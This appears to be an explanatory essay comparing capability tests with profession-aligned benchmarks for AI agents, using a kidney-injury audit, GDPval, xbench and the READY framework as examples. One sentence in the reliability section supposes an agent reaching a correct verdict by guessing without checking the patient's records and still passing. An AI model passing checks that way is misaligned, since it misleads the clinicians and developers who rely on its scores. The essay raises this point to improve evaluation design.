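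| User | Main question | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher diagnosing a failure | Which skill is weak? | Capability tests of the separate skills |
| Developer checking a new version | Has anything got worse? | Quick automated tests of either kind |
| Buyer choosing a product | Will it do our work well enough at an acceptable cost? | Tasks from the buyer's own work |
| Government assessing risk | How much harm could somebody do with it? | Capability tests of dangerous skills |

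### Finding out which skill failed

In one of the medical audits that Chatrath and colleagues used, the agent has to decide whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It must find the patient's normal level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. It must then find when the scan took place, read later blood tests, check whether the patient was already on long-term dialysis and apply a clinical standard.

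An invented patient has a normal level of 0.9 milligrams per decilitre. A blood test at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, 43 hours after the scan at 2 p.m. on Monday, shows 1.3. The standard counts a rise of 0.3 within 48 hours as an injury, and this patient's level rose by 0.4, so the right answer is yes.

An agent could wrongly answer "no" for several reasons. It might count from 8 a.m. on Monday, when a doctor ordered the scan, which would put the blood test an hour outside the limit. It might mistake an unusual earlier reading of 1.1 for the patient's normal level. Or it might apply only the standard's other threshold, a rise of 50%. Each error leads to the same wrong answer and a score of zero.

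Running more audits doesn't show which step an agent needs to improve. Suppose the verdict depends on three steps and any mistake makes it wrong. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would pass about 73% of audits (0.9³), and so would one that is perfect at two steps and gets the third right 73% of the time. Fixing the weak step would bring the second agent to 100%, but perfecting any one step would bring the first only to 81%.

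Capability tests can distinguish between these agents. One could supply medical records and require only the time of each scan, while another could supply all the figures and require only a decision under the standard.

Researchers can also read the record of the failed run, but the fault may be hard to find. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own. A run can also contain several faults. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that forgets a constraint, makes a false assumption and builds on its earlier mistakes. Even the best models are poor at finding the step that caused a failure, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026).

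*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a way to test separate skills within a whole task, developed for agents that navigate using images and instructions. The method checks each capability at every step, identifies which errors led to a failure, and traces the failure to the earliest of them.

An agent can pass a test of one skill and still fail when a task combines that skill with others. For example, it might read scan times correctly in a short test but lose track of them in a record covering ten years. A researcher who suspects this can rerun the original audit with the correct scan time supplied. If the verdict is now right, the original error probably came from the scan time.

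### Checking each new version

A capability test is the better choice when developers need results quickly. Grading one model on GDPval takes roughly 2,000 hours of experts' time, so grading a new version every week would take about 104,000 hours a year, the work of some 50 full-time experts.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends automated tests that can run on every change. It distinguishes tests of what an agent can't yet do reliably from regression tests, which check that the agent can still do what it did before. Scores should start low on the first kind and be near 100% on regression tests. Once agents master a test of the first kind, developers can reuse it as a regression test, so a saturated benchmark is still useful to them.

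Easy tests are also better at detecting a decline. If an agent's pass rate on 100 tasks falls from 99% to 94%, the drop is about twice the standard error of the difference. A drop from 50% to 45% is less than one standard error, so a developer could easily dismiss it as chance.

Automated tests can also produce badly wrong scores. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the marking program rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. After a researcher fixed several such faults and used a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%.

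The developer mainly needs fast, repeatable marking, which profession-aligned tests can also provide. Most tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* come from professional work, and ordinary code marks them. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, and these could be failures at accounting or at using a browser.

### Choosing a product

A buyer with one job in mind should normally test agents on that job. General tests can miss what matters to the buyer, even in a field as well tested as coding. Qodo, a code-review start-up, was initially unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its own short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks, and it then built a test that captured them.

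Capability scores are useful for drawing up a shortlist of models. They may also be the best evidence available to a company that wants one model for many kinds of work, or for work that no professional benchmark covers. NIST, the US standards institute, says in draft guidance that automated benchmarks can inform purchasing and are particularly useful to organisations short of time or expertise, but that they can't meet every purpose of an evaluation.

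### Measuring dangerous abilities

A government has to choose which abilities to test by the harm they could do. A benchmark designer who chose tasks by wages or market size would never include help with making a biological weapon, because no lawful employer pays for it, and xbench's formula would give it a value of about zero.

It also has to interpret the results differently. If an agent completes a cyberattack in 2% of attempts, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). An employer would consider an agent with the same success rate useless. Customers usually need an agent that succeeds every time, and one that succeeds 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of getting three tasks in a row right.

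Profession-aligned benchmarks can also miss a dangerous ability, since a low biology score on a test like GDPx may reflect a strict safety filter rather than a lack of knowledge. A government has to test the model without the filter to find out what could happen if someone bypassed it.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that misuse tests are essentially tests of a person working with an AI, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. A person might supply a step that the model can't do. But a government also needs to test agents on their own, since some could cause harm without help from a skilled person.

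### Price and social value

One objection to profession-aligned tests is that price is a poor guide to what benefits society. If an influencer campaign moves $1 million of sales from one air fryer to a nearly identical one, the public gains almost nothing, even though the winning brand gains a lot. Helping someone claim a disability benefit may do far more good, but the person who needs that help can't pay much for it.

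xbench's designers don't resolve this. Chen and colleagues say they believe AI will ultimately increase human welfare through greater efficiency and new business models, but they offer no measure of welfare and no evidence that their chosen professions would contribute most to it.

A defender of profession-aligned benchmarks can reply that a price at least shows that somebody wants the work, while a difficult puzzle may be of no use to anyone. Capability tests don't measure social value either. Designers can also keep using professional tasks but select them differently, as JobBench does by asking workers what they want help with. So the objection is a good reason not to use market size to decide which work matters, but it is only a weak argument against testing agents on real work.

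### Benchmarks as training targets

Developers train agents to do well on prominent benchmarks, so a benchmark built around a job may speed up the automation of that job. This is partly what xbench's designers want. Chen and colleagues say a professional benchmark can define the ideal product and give developers a direction. HSG calls the agent in such tests a "digital employee" and says specialised tests in coding, customer service and medicine have sped up technical progress.

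Kulveit and colleagues argue that tests of AI working alone steer developers towards replacing people. They would rather measure how much better a person does with AI than without it. A team's results can't be inferred from its members' separate scores. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that improving an AI's accuracy when it works alone can make a team of a person and an AI less effective, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong. Chatrath and colleagues cite a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

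The objection applies just as much to capability tests. Kulveit and colleagues' examples of the problem include tests of general knowledge and the game of Go. Tying a benchmark to revenue probably strengthens the incentive, because developers can sell the skill they train, but the basic problem is that the AI works alone. A professional benchmark could instead give a headhunter an agent and measure how many good candidates they find together.

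It is also unclear how much benchmarks affect the way people use AI. Kulveit and colleagues report that Anthropic classified 52% of tasks as assisting people rather than replacing their effort, up from 47% in 2025, even though most benchmarks tested AI alone throughout that time. Those figures cover one company's users and come from an automatic classifier, so they are weak evidence against the objection. The evidence for the objection is not much stronger, because it is largely economic theory about how technology affects jobs.

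### Who builds the benchmarks?

Many of the organisations behind professional benchmarks have money at stake. HSG invests in technology companies. Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI sell experts' work to AI developers, and OpenAI sells models that GDPval tests.

These interests can bias scores in different directions. An AI developer gains from high scores, while a company that sells training data may gain from low ones, because they suggest that models need more training data. An investor may gain most from evidence that a market is about to open. Bias may also affect the choice of tasks, where it is harder to spot than a marking error.

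A designer can reply that firms with a stake in the result often have the best access to real work. HSG got marketing companies to share clients' briefs and choices, which an academic group might have struggled to do. A stake in the result also doesn't prove that anyone distorted it. In OpenAI's first GDPval results, for example, the best model came from Anthropic. Capability tests can have the same problem, because AI developers and investors build those too.

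Outsiders can reduce the risk by rerunning the tests and checking the tasks, as Brand and Burnham did when they found broken links in GDPval. But that requires access to the tasks, and publishing them makes it easier for models to learn the answers.

A public body could keep a set of tasks private and test every model on them. Defense One (2026) describes a similar NIST programme that gives models unseen data and scores them all in the same way. The programme begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can choose not to take part.

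### What both kinds leave out

An agent can pass every test of its skills and still be a poor addition to a workplace. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents, published between January 2023 and April 2025. Technical measures such as accuracy appeared in 83% of the papers, safety measures in 53%, and human factors such as trust and ease of use in 30%. Only 15% covered both technical performance and human factors, and 5% followed an agent over time.

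The exact figures are doubtful. The same paper reports technical measures in 96% of academic papers and 87% of industry ones, so the overall share should lie between those two numbers, but it is given as 83%. The figures for human factors have the same problem. The general pattern is still believable, because accuracy is much easier to measure than trust.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose judging agents on technical performance, human factors, stability over time and fit with the context, such as a workplace's rules and routines. In the kidney audit, a clinician who trusts the agent too much will accept wrong verdicts, while one who trusts it too little will redo every audit and save no time. The agent may also get worse when the hospital changes how it records scans.

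Professional benchmarks do better than most capability tests on context, but they rarely cover human factors or changes over time.

The paper's evidence that these omissions cause failures is less convincing for today's agents because its cases are mostly chatbots and older systems, such as a McDonald's drive-through assistant that added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order. The cases show that systems with good test results can fail in use, but they don't show how often current agents fail.

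Jafari Meimandi and colleagues also suggest combining the four into a weighted average, with example weights of 0.3 for technical performance, 0.25 for human factors, 0.2 for stability and 0.25 for context. An agent that scored zero on human factors and full marks on the other three would get 0.75 out of 1, even though it would be useless if nobody trusted it enough to use it. Setting a minimum standard for each of the four would avoid this.

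### Reliability and safe conduct

The READY framework, which Chatrath and colleagues developed mainly at Scale AI, applies a minimum standard to the agent and its human reviewers together. In the medical audits, the researchers used half of the 750 cases to choose how confident an agent had to be before its answer could skip review. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the joint reliability of agent and reviewers reached 76%.

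GLM-5.2 was one of the three most accurate of the 16 agents on the first half, at 75.7%, but it failed to qualify. Its rule sent only 10.9% of cases to a clinician, and the combined reliability of 76.2% was too close to the target to rule out chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, so its only rule that met the researchers' requirements sent every case to a clinician.

Across the agents, accuracy was almost uncorrelated (−0.12) with the ability to assign more confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. That ability would be useful in any profession, so it is a good subject for a capability test.

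Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a case reviewed by a clinician would end with the right answer 90% of the time, but no clinicians reviewed the cases. The results also come from one kind of work, and agents may judge their own errors better or worse in other kinds.

To account for safe conduct, an organisation using the framework can also require that the agent reach the correct answer without a serious fault in the process, or set a limit on the risk of severe errors. But the main results count only whether the verdict was right, so an agent that guessed correctly without checking the patient's records would still pass. Security, privacy and legal requirements need separate checks.

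### Using both kinds together

xbench's two tracks are one attempt to combine the approaches, with results on the general track guiding the choice of professional tests. HSG is now watching long-term memory, negotiation and the ability to discover problems. Progress in these could lead it to test parts of a recruiter's job that it has so far left out, such as negotiating pay.

HSG describes a sequence that runs mainly from capability tests to professional tests, but the reverse is just as useful. If agents keep failing kidney audits because they confuse the time of a scan with the time of the order, a developer can write a short test of that skill and run it on every new version. The developer can then check with little effort whether a repair has fixed a problem that the professional test showed to matter.

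To choose between agents, Kulveit and colleagues propose starting with cheap tests of the AI alone, then using simulated people to try out ways for people and the AI to work together, and testing with real people before deployment. Using capability scores to narrow ten models to three, then grading only those three on GDPval, would save about 14,000 hours of experts' time. The first cut should err towards keeping models, because capability scores are a poor guide to which of several leading models will do a particular job best.

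Designers can also make one task provide both kinds of information. Wang and colleagues suggest using records of people doing the work to create intermediate checkpoints. The kidney audit could then have one mark for the verdict, which the hospital cares about. Separate marks for the normal creatinine level, the scan time and the use of the standard would help a developer. The checkpoints should cover facts the agent has to establish rather than the order in which it uses its tools. Anthropic found that tests requiring a fixed sequence of steps were too rigid, because agents regularly find valid methods that the designers hadn't expected.
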